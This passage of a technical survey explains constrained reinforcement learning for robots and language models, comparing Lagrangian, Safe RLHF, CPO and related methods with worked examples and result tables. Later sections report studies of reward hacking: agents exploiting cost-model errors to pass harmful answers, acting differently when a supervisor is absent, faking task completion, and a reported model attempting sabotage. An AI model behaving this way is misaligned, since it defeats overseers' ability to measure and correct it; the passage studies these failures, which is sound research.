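| Training | Stays in drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 | Overall, stage 1 | Overall, stage 2 |
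|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, mixing first | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, standardising first | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned fixed weights, mixing first | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned fixed weights, standardising first | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
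| Learned multipliers, mixing first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Learned multipliers, standardising first | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With equal fixed weights, and with reward and cost mixed before normalisation, the car made more progress but left the drivable area in 37.5% of scenes, compared with 21.1% before this training. The tuned weights did little better, although leaving the drivable area carried a penalty of 0.8 and a perfect task score added only 0.05. The penalty easily exceeded the extra reward per unit of extra cost, as the condition requires, but it still had little effect.

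Divisors that differ between prompts could explain this decline. In an easy scene, all 16 plans may stay on the road, and the update then rewards faster driving at full strength. The network could then drive faster in harder scenes too. Girgis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the test scenes were harder than the training scenes, so some of the decline may be due to poor generalisation.

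Learning the multipliers helped more than changing the order. With mixing first, learned multipliers raised drivable-area compliance to 0.887, from 0.643 with the tuned weights, and standardising first added another 0.041. With mixing first, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to 1 and the weight on the task reward fell almost to 0, but progress kept rising until late in training, when it declined, and compliance never reached its target. With standardising first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. At around 2,500 steps, collisions increased and the weight moved from the drivable area to the collision constraint.

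The best result on the drivable area, 0.928, was well below the target of 0.99. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences may not mean much.

The model scored lower overall after training with the overall score as the reward, even though breaking any hard rule reduces that score to zero. If all 16 plans in a group break some rule, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them, not even which plan came closest to being safe. If all 16 follow the rules, only the task score matters.

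PPO-Lagrangian had the best overall score in stage 2 and avoided at-fault collisions most often in both stages, although it made the least progress. Its critic had a separate output for the reward and each constraint, so it did not depend on group statistics the way GRPO does. However, the critic is a second model of the same size that also has to be run and trained. Standardising first makes GRPO better at handling constraints, but these results don't show that GRPO is the best algorithm for this task.

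### Short answers against correct ones

In a third experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The task reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required answers to be correct, in the right format and whole numbers. GDPO, a baseline, used standardised rewards but no learned multipliers. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the average length in tokens.

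| Model size | Target for correctness | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Learned multipliers, mixing first | Learned multipliers, standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4%; 347 | 62.9%; 297 | 64.0%; 247 | 71.2%; 293 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2%; 753 | 77.0%; 330 | 75.1%; 335 | 80.2%; 350 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1%; 328 | 76.8%; 127 | 73.1%; 120 | 88.7%; 257 |

The contrast is clearest in the largest model. Its answers were very short with mixing first or GDPO, and about a quarter were wrong. With standardising first, they were twice as long and 11% were wrong, about the same as with PPO-Lagrangian.

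No method reached its target on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all the targets on the training problems, and they describe the difference as a small shift, though it is 22 percentage points for the largest model under mixing first. If that model was correct 95% of the time in training, the multiplier was enforcing the constraint there, and something other than weak enforcement must explain the low test score.

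### What standardising first gives up

Standardising first protects the constraint against a strong task reward. As with the rescaled gradients of Spoor and colleagues, the same weight deters the two-route robot whether the fast route earns 10 or 100. But standardising also changes the problem that training solves because, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, it does not preserve the original Lagrangian.

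Training can still meet the budget after this change because the multiplier's update uses the raw cost. If training settles at a positive λ, the mean cost equals the budget. But the policy may not earn the highest reward possible within that budget, because standardising changes how much each prompt counts.

Standardising costs within each prompt's group also removes differences in severity between prompts. Suppose the robot scrapes a wall, with a cost of 1, on some trips for one prompt, and crosses a railway line, with a cost of 100, on equally many trips for another. Both violations then get the same standardised cost. Standardising also magnifies small differences, so if a cost model gives 16 harmless answers slightly different scores, those differences become a full-sized penalty. Yes-or-no costs avoid both problems but treat every violation as equally bad.

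Ichihara and colleagues warn that giving standardised objectives equal weight can be wrong when they differ in importance, as safety and style do. Equal weights can also stop the model from improving. In their test with a reward for answer quality and a conflicting reward for length, the version that standardised each reward separately stayed close to the starting model on both.

*SafeDojo* (2026) standardises first, then applies an ordinary, unbounded multiplier, to train robot arms to work around obstacles. In simulation, its arms completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best alternative. It also trained the arms in a learned video simulator, which the alternative did not use, so the gain may have little to do with standardising.

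*SafeDojo*'s results depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value. On one task, the collision-free success rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, so λ had little time to adjust from a poor starting value. At the chosen checkpoint, the predicted cost was 0.10, half the budget. This cost averages a network's predictions of contact over the riskiest moments of imagined trips, and *SafeDojo* cautions that the result does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

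## What happens when language models are trained with a learned safety cost?

Researchers who want to constrain a language model train a second model, the cost model, to score how harmful an answer is, because no formula can measure harm in text the way a simulator can count a robot's collisions. Dai, Pan and colleagues believe *Safe RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023) was the first method to combine such a constraint with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from people's judgements of its answers.

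### Separate judgements of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators say which of two answers they prefer overall. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the instruction better and a refusal is safer, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgements separately. Annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

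The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. It predicts that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. This is harmless for a reward, but a cost model needs a meaningful zero if a designer is to set a limit on its scores. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model C on the safety labels as well. For a pair in which answer a is more harmful than answer b, training minimises

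−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers, and the other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. In the first round of training, this cost model predicted the safety label correctly for 96% of test answers. A model trained on the rankings alone managed 55%, little better than a coin toss.

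### How Safe RLHF adjusts λ

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the mean cost instead, which is what makes safety compensation possible. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. PPO improves the language model with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the reward and λ/(1 + λ) on the cost, and after each step λ changes according to

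ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores, and α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive but makes it move slowly when it is small. Suppose the mean cost is 2 above the limit and α is 0.01, its value in the first round. λ needs about 45 steps to rise from 1 to 10, but about 450 to rise from 0.1 to 1. The first round lasted only about 300 steps. If λ had fallen to 0.1 while the answers were safe, and the model had then started giving harmful answers that earned high reward, the round would have ended before λ had risen back to 1. Dai and colleagues used an α of 0.04 in the later rounds, which makes λ move four times as fast.

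### Three rounds of training

In each round, the current model wrote new answers, annotators judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running PPO again. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that had worked. One of these prompts asked for the ideal murder weapon. The model said it could not answer, described which weapons would suit, and then repeated that it could not answer.

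The starting model was Alpaca-7B. Annotators judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. People also compared the models' answers head to head, and the Elo rating calculated from these comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

These gains don't show how much the multiplier contributed, because each round also used new prompts, judgements and cost models. Dai and colleagues' comparison with fixed penalties is more informative. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but both were still worse than Safe RLHF.

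Alpaca-7B is long out of date, but researchers have extended Safe RLHF more often than they have replaced it. Rectified policy optimisation, Certifiable Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF all keep a separate reward and cost and change the form of the constraint or add a test. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on preference data. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that the last policy converges, not only the average. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Safe RLHF's objective and released reward and cost models, though in a test on a model with only 70 million parameters.

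### Why λ is easy to find in the ideal problem

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref. The constrained problem is then

maximise E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ d

Think of a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer to each prompt. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in these probabilities, just as they were linear in occupancy measures. The KL term is strictly convex, which means that if we average two different policies, the result has a lower KL than the average of theirs. Subtracting it makes the objective strictly concave, so there are no ties like the robot's at λ = 6. Each λ has exactly one best policy:

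π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy thus starts from what the original model would write and shifts probability towards answers that score well after the penalty. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β E_x[ log E_ref exp( (r − λc)/β ) ] + λd

E_x averages over prompts and E_ref over the starting model's answers. The slope of g is d − J_C(π_λ), as before. The second derivative of g is the variance of the cost among π_λ's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so the mean cost can't rise as λ rises. An engineer can therefore find λ by binary search, checking at each value whether the mean cost is above the limit and discarding the half of the range that can't contain the answer.

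Suppose the two-route robot originally took each route half the time, and β is 1. Its best probability of going fast is 1/(1 + e^(λ − 6)), the same as with the entropy bonus, and this equals 0.1 when λ is about 8.2. The first value tried in a search between 0 and 16 is 8, where the robot goes fast 12% of the time. The second is 12, where it almost never does. Eight tries narrow the range to less than 0.1. If the fast route earns 100, λ has to be about 98.2, and a search between 0 and 128 takes eleven tries to narrow the range as far. The additive update in the earlier training example took 214 rounds just to pass 96.

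The problem is concave in the probabilities but not in the weights of a neural network, so training may still fail to reach π_λ. Safe RLHF also departs from the formula by including the drift penalty in both the reward and the cost, so the penalty keeps its full weight β while the weight on the reward shrinks to 1/(1 + λ). As λ rises, the penalty therefore becomes stronger relative to the reward than a fixed β would imply, which holds the model closer to its starting point.

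### Finding λ before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula for g to avoid alternating between updates to the policy and λ. They score a set of the starting model's answers for helpfulness and safety, and find λ* from the scores alone. They then train the language model once, with λ* fixed. A second version uses human preference data and needs no separate reward and safety models.

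Their constraint requires the trained model to beat the starting model's mean safety score by a chosen margin. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt shifts both models' means equally, so the constraint doesn't depend on where the scores' zero lies. In a demonstration that used Safe RLHF's cost model to score 128 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the search for λ* converged quickly at several margins. An engineer can reuse the same scores to try another margin or another β.

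Huang and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for updating λ from a policy that is only partly trained for the current λ, because the measured cost then gives the wrong slope for g. Their own method, however, does not correct λ* once it is fixed, even if the trained model is less safe than the formula predicted.

Rare answers are one reason this could happen. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and that answer earns 10 more reward than any other. With β = 1 and no penalty, the best policy would give it 69% of the time, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Sampling 128 answers per prompt would miss it on about 99 prompts out of 100, so the calculated λ* would be too low. Similarly, the robot's shortcut through the hospital ward became known only after the penalty had been set.

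### Choosing among answers without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. Its method, LARA, finds λ by binary search, then uses r − λc to steer the model's output. In the most successful version, best-of-N, the model writes 20 answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Twenty ordinary samples will seldom include an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries, so this version is less exposed to the problem of rare answers.

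They found λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To allow for error, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples and took the value that only 2.5% of the results exceeded. All of this took about two minutes. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B at different limits on the mean cost.

| Limit on mean cost | λ | Mean cost of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.5 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
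| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5 | No solution | – |

Between −4.25 and −4.5, λ rises tenfold while the mean cost falls by only 0.14. The same thing happened with the robot and the blind corner, where the last reductions in cost were the hardest to achieve. At −5, no multiplier helps, because the unchanged model doesn't produce enough answers with such low costs.

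For best-of-N, λ is only approximately the solution to the constrained problem, though Chittepu and colleagues call this interpretation exact. The ideal policy π_λ gives each answer a probability that depends on β, while best-of-N always returns the top answer, whatever β is. In the sweep, the method still met every limit it could.

They then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF as judges. For Llama-3.2-3B they set the limit at −4, which gave a λ of about 0.6. Without a penalty, best-of-N chose very harmful answers, and with λ = 2 it lost helpfulness for little gain in safety. With the calculated λ, its answers were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as safe. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and safety, so retraining the model had some benefit.

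When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, Safe RLHF again came first, but the value of λ made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models. Both of GPT-4o-mini's scores therefore seem to reflect overall quality. They conclude that the Safe RLHF models are better judges of whether a constraint holds.

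That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the two cost models share blind spots, since LARA's own was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset from the same research programme as Safe RLHF. Raising λ could then lower both scores without making the answers much less harmful. Human ratings would help to decide between the explanations.

### When the cost model is wrong

The constraint applies to the cost model's score, which can be low even when an answer is very harmful. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a dangerous request: one that is openly harmful, one that is just as harmful but worded so that the cost model scores it as safe, and one that is safe. The last three columns of the table give each answer's reward minus λ times its score.

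| Answer | Reward | Score from cost model | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −40 |
| Harmful but misjudged | 8 | −2 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Safe | 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

Raising λ moves the model from the openly harmful answer to the misjudged one, but never to the safe one, because the misjudged answer stays ahead of the safe one by 4 at every λ. If the limit on the mean score is 0, giving only the misjudged answer keeps the mean below the limit, so λ falls. It settles near 0.29, where the model gives the openly harmful answer two times in seven and the misjudged one the other five. The mean score is then exactly 0, which meets the limit even though every answer is harmful.

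The stricter constraints described earlier don't fix this. Penalising only positive scores would remove the openly harmful answer but leave the misjudged one. The model would also pass HC-RLHF's safety test, because the test uses the same scores.

Whether the language model exploits such a mistake depends on the task reward. If the misjudged answer earned 3 instead of 8, the safe answer would score higher at every λ. The more a reward model favours detailed compliance with dangerous requests, the more of the cost model's mistakes the language model can exploit to raise its training score.

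Cost models make many mistakes. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and 86% in the third, after the researchers had added the prompts from their attacks. These figures come from a fixed set of answers, but a model in training shifts towards answers that score well, so unsafe answers that the cost model classifies as safe can become more common than they were in the test set. This may partly explain why GPT-4o, in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, rated far fewer of Safe RLHF's answers safe than the cost model did.

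Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the designers wanted. They therefore compared versions of the model from different points in training, partly by human judgement, and kept one that had trained enough but not too much. New annotations in each round also corrected some of the cost model's errors. Collecting the data took about three weeks per round, and the annotations cost around $70,000 in total. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps, because it keeps the answers closer to those that people have judged.

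### Limiting the reward instead

Another remedy is to stop rewarding the model once a higher score no longer means a better answer. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which this happens the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality.

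When the model was trained on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell as the reward kept rising. Because the two rewards were correlated, quality peaked at a different point when they were combined. An engineer who tunes each reward model alone may therefore stop at the wrong point.

The constrained methods use the proxy points as targets. The most successful one keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its target. This requires a multiplier that can be negative, because a positive multiplier pushes a reward up when it is below its target and a negative one pushes it down when it is above. A related method, which only required each reward to reach its target, did nearly as well. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers allowed the same number of preliminary runs for choosing those weights. Targets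 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

But maximising the rewards while keeping each one below its target worked less well, apparently because training was unstable. So the form of the constraint matters as well as the target.

In the example with three answers, suppose the reward is capped at 4. The misjudged answer and the safe one then score the same at every λ, and the drift penalty favours whichever the starting model gives more often. Capping the reward removes the incentive to find answers that the cost model misjudges, but it doesn't penalise those answers.

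Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding a proxy point requires some access to the true objective, for example by pausing training to ask human judges. They also tried searching for the targets during a single run, which saved a lot of computation but still needed regular quality measurements. None of their experiments included a safety cost, so they did not test whether the method would protect a cost model from a strong helpfulness reward.

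### Safety goals that the training signal omits

A cost function can also leave out part of what the designer cares about. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of small grid games that researchers designed in 2017 to test AI safety. Each of the relevant games has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which also reflects what the designer wanted. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal.

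In one game, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward penalizes it every time. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden reward. In another game, the agent should water tomatoes but can also make them only look watered. The same model scored 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden reward.

Sometimes the hidden reward was higher than the visible one. In a game with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden reward of 41.27 and a visible reward of −1.64. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect and walked into it, so a good safety score can come from a misunderstanding.

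Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward using GRPO. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden rewards, with no such gap between them. In the supervisor game, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden one, although training stopped before it fully converged. In a boat race, models learned to step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The larger ones earned about 22 in visible reward and almost nothing in hidden reward.

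Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer credit for individual steps didn't change these results. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models never tried the safe strategy because they were competent enough to find a rewarding one immediately. A cost term might not have solved this either, because GRPO provides no learning signal from a cost that every attempt in a group shares, and these groups had only four attempts.

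The prompts withheld the goal, so some of the failures may be due to ambiguity. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96 without further training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned more than twice that without being told, so the missing instruction explains only part of the gap between the two models.

### Training prompts and later use

Even an accurate cost model limits harm only on the prompts used in training, so a language model can meet the limit on those prompts and still behave badly on others. Dai and colleagues trained their Safe RLHF models on single questions and answers, and they list longer conversations as future work.

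Anthropic researchers reported a clear example of such a gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts fixed its behaviour in chat tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where the model takes a series of actions with tools. More varied safety training worked better.

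Neither this study nor the one on grid games tested a Lagrangian method, so they are not evidence that constrained training fails. But the multiplier λ responds only to the cost measured in training. If the training prompts are all chats and the chats are safe, λ falls even if the model behaves unsafely when it uses tools.

LARA's safety margin has the same limitation. Chittepu and colleagues chose a high estimate of λ partly in case users' prompts differ from the ones they calibrated on. But resampling the same 2,000 prompts shows only how much λ varies by chance within that set, not how it would change with kinds of request the set doesn't contain.

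Outsiders can't easily tell how commercial developers handle this trade-off. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI (for GPT-4) and Anthropic reported that their RLHF included prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. An outsider can't tell from this how much weight safety had against helpfulness, or whether that weight changed during training. Dai and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of separate reward models whose weights people had to adjust by hand. These reports date from 2022 and 2023 and reveal little about how developers train current models.

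## Can safety be given priority instead of a price?

A safety penalty fails when the agent gains more reward by breaking the constraint than it loses in penalties. Some methods therefore try to give safety priority, so that the agent pursues reward only within the constraint. The two-route robot is a simple test of these methods. If the fast route's reward rises from 10 to 100 and the budget stays at 0.1, the robot should not take that route more often.

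### Restricting each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, made the budget a condition on every policy update. From the current policy π_k, their method (CPO) looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages of an action under the current policy. The first condition limits the new policy's predicted cost. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the prediction uses states that the current policy visited.

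If the robot starts on the slow route, CPO raises p in small steps and stops at 0.1, whether the fast route earns 10 or 100. CPO computes a new multiplier to solve each update, so the multiplier can go straight to 96, a value the ordinary update took 214 rounds to reach. If the robot is so far over budget that no nearby policy meets the condition, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost.

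The prediction can be wrong, however. Achiam and colleagues prove that an update exceeds the budget by at most

√(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest change in expected cost advantage that the new policy causes in any state. The task reward doesn't appear in this bound, but the bound can be loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.01, it allows an excess of 14, while an agent with a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 100.

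In the CPO tests, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area, or collect apples without touching bombs. With an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, a four-legged robot kept its safety cost roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose sharply. CPO kept costs close to the limit in every task. With a fixed penalty of 1, the same robot had very large costs, and a penalty of 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward.

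CPO did less well in later comparisons, including the Safety Gym tests, where Lagrangian methods matched or beat it. With a neural network, CPO also has to approximate its update and estimate costs from samples. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that errors in these approximations and estimates can make even a cost-reducing step violate the constraints, so its method shrinks each step until the estimates satisfy the constraints. Researchers still use CPO as a starting point, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

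### Giving each state an allowance

Control engineers prove that a system is stable by finding a quantity that never increases as the system moves, called a Lyapunov function. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses such a function, L(s), as an allowance for future cost in each state. The policy must satisfy

E[ c(s, a) + γL(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

in every state, and the starting state's allowance must be at most d. The cost of the next step and the allowance after it then fit within the present allowance. Applying the inequality again at each later step shows that the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), and so at most d. A larger reward can't change this.

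The method computes the allowances from a policy that the designer already knows is safe. Each state's allowance is that policy's expected future cost plus a share of the unused budget. How the method divides the budget affects the reward. Suppose the robot makes two trips with a total budget of 0.2, and the fast route earns 10 on the first trip and 100 on the second. An allowance of 0.1 for each trip gives an expected reward of 18.2, while saving the whole budget for the second trip gives 27.2. The 2018 paper sets the allowances by linear programming. It proves that the method always returns a feasible policy, and that this policy is optimal under certain technical assumptions.

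*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks that control quantities such as motor force, and tested it in simulation and on a real robot. The researchers say that every policy during training is safe if the networks that estimate cost make no errors. Because these networks do make errors, they add a safeguard step that reduces cost.

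Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, avoid calculating the allowances. They train one network to estimate the cost so far and another to estimate the cost still to come, and require the sum to stay within the budget in every state. Their guarantee holds only if the policy changes slowly. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a policy whose cost is 5 below the budget, each update may change the probability of any action by at most 2.5 in a million. The final policy may collect less reward than the budget allows.

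### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier or allowance. Before each update, its algorithm estimates the policy's cost. If the estimate is at most d + η, where d is the cost limit and η is a small tolerance, the update raises reward. Otherwise, it lowers cost. At the end, the algorithm returns a policy picked at random from those that passed the check.

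This reacts to a violation and returns to the task immediately, whereas a multiplier that has risen too high takes time to fall. Xu and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes, both the lost reward and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. They compare this with the 1/T^¼ rate for constraint violation in an earlier analysis of primal-dual training with function approximation.

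A large reward can still keep the robot over budget for most of training. Suppose η is 0 and each update moves p by 0.01 times the slope of the reward or the cost. If the fast route is worth 10, a reward step raises p by 0.06 and a cost step lowers it by 0.01, so p moves between 0.10 and 0.16. If the fast route is worth 100, one reward step takes p from 0.10 to 1, and returning to 0.10 takes 90 cost steps. The returned policy still meets the budget, but the robot is over budget in 90 of 91 rounds. Limiting the size of each update, as TRPO does, would prevent these jumps.

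### Penalising the approach to the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that grows before the agent reaches its budget. Let g be the predicted cost minus the budget. The penalty is

φ(g) = −(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²

φ(g) = τg − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

Each update of the policy's weights θ then increases G, which is the expected reward advantage minus φ(g), plus an exploration bonus:

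θ ← θ + √(2δ) H⁻¹∇G / √(∇Gᵀ H⁻¹∇G)

The matrix H measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the policy, and using it keeps the policy change about the same size in each update. The bonus applies near the limit and favours actions with a large effect on cost. Its formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises cost can receive as large a bonus as one that lowers it, although Yang and colleagues say the bonus does not reward unsafe behaviour.

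The slope of φ acts as a multiplier. It equals 1/(τ(d − J_C)) while the agent is well within budget, and it never exceeds τ. With τ = 20 and no bonus, the original robot settles at p = 0.092 and earns 4.55, slightly less than the best possible 4.6. If the fast route earns 100, stopping the robot from always taking it requires a multiplier of 96, but the slope is at most 20, so the robot always goes fast. A larger reward can therefore still lead the agent to violate the constraint unless the designer also raises τ.

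This example also conflicts with the paper's proposition that the method accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods from any starting policy. An uncapped multiplier would eventually reach 96, while the barrier's penalty would stay too low forever.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained four running robots with six seeds each and set the cost limits at half the cost that an unconstrained agent incurred. The table compares their method (PCPO) with TRPO-Lagrangian and IPO, an older barrier method. Each cell lists the reward, then the cost.

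| Robot | Cost limit | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342; 239 | 1,307; 259 | 1,096; 247 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,572; 313 | 2,785; 295 | 3,138; 344 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752; 449 | 3,444; 467 | 3,966; 505 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747; 432 | 3,303; 515 | 3,835; 476 |

Of the seven methods tested, only PCPO and EPO met all four limits on average, and PCPO got more reward than EPO every time. These results support using an early penalty at ordinary reward levels. The main experiment did not vary the size of the task reward, so it did not test the effect of the cap.

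### Turning down the reward where danger is high

Instead of raising the penalty, Zhou and colleagues reduce the reward signal in dangerous situations. With one cost, their method, objective suppression, makes an action more likely the higher it scores on

e^(−κQ_C(s, a)) Q_R(s, a) − w Q_C(s, a)²

Q_R and Q_C are the expected future reward and cost after taking action a in state s. The constant κ sets how quickly danger reduces the reward, and w is the weight on the cost. With several costs, the exponent contains their sum, and each cost has its own weight.

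With κ = 1 and w = 1, the fast route scores 10 × 0.37 − 1 = 2.7 and the slow route scores 4, so the robot takes the slow route. If the fast route earns 100, it scores about 36 and the robot always takes it. To prevent this, κ has to be about 3, and for a reward of 1,000 it has to be about 5.3. A fixed penalty would have to be 96 and 996 for the same two rewards, so suppression works better for large rewards. But it does little to prevent rare accidents. At κ = 3, a shortcut that causes a collision one time in a hundred keeps 97% of its reward.

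Zhou and colleagues combined suppression with Recovery RL, which switches to a second policy when the predicted risk is too high. They tested the combination on a four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles without falling over, and on a simulated car. The table gives averages over five seeds for the robot and three for the car. The last column counts falls for the robot and lane departures for the car.

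| Task | Method | Reward | Collisions | Falls or lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Fixed penalties | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Robot | Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| Robot | With suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Robot | With suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Car | Fixed penalties | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Car | Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Car | With suppression | 83.2 | 0.08 | 13.0 |

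The car had a third as many collisions with suppression as with Recovery RL alone. It also earned a third less reward, a loss that Zhou and colleagues call small. Since the reward measured progress along the route, some of the improvement may come from driving a shorter distance. Collisions per unit of reward still fell by about half. On the robot, the weaker setting of κ led to fewer collisions than the stronger one, which the formula does not explain.

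Some reward designs go further and remove the reward completely when a requirement fails, as GDPO's length reward did for wrong answers.

### Putting safety first in a ranking

Lexicographic reinforcement learning compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to choose between policies that are equally safe. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) gives algorithms for any number of objectives ranked by priority.

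Under a strict ranking, the two-route robot chooses p = 0 at any reward, because every fast trip adds cost. Adding a tolerance makes the ranking more useful. If the robot may choose any policy whose cost is within 0.1 of the lowest possible, it picks p = 0.1, as it did under the budget, and p stays at 0.1 even if the fast route earns 100. The tolerance limits cost as the budget did, so the designer still has to choose a number.

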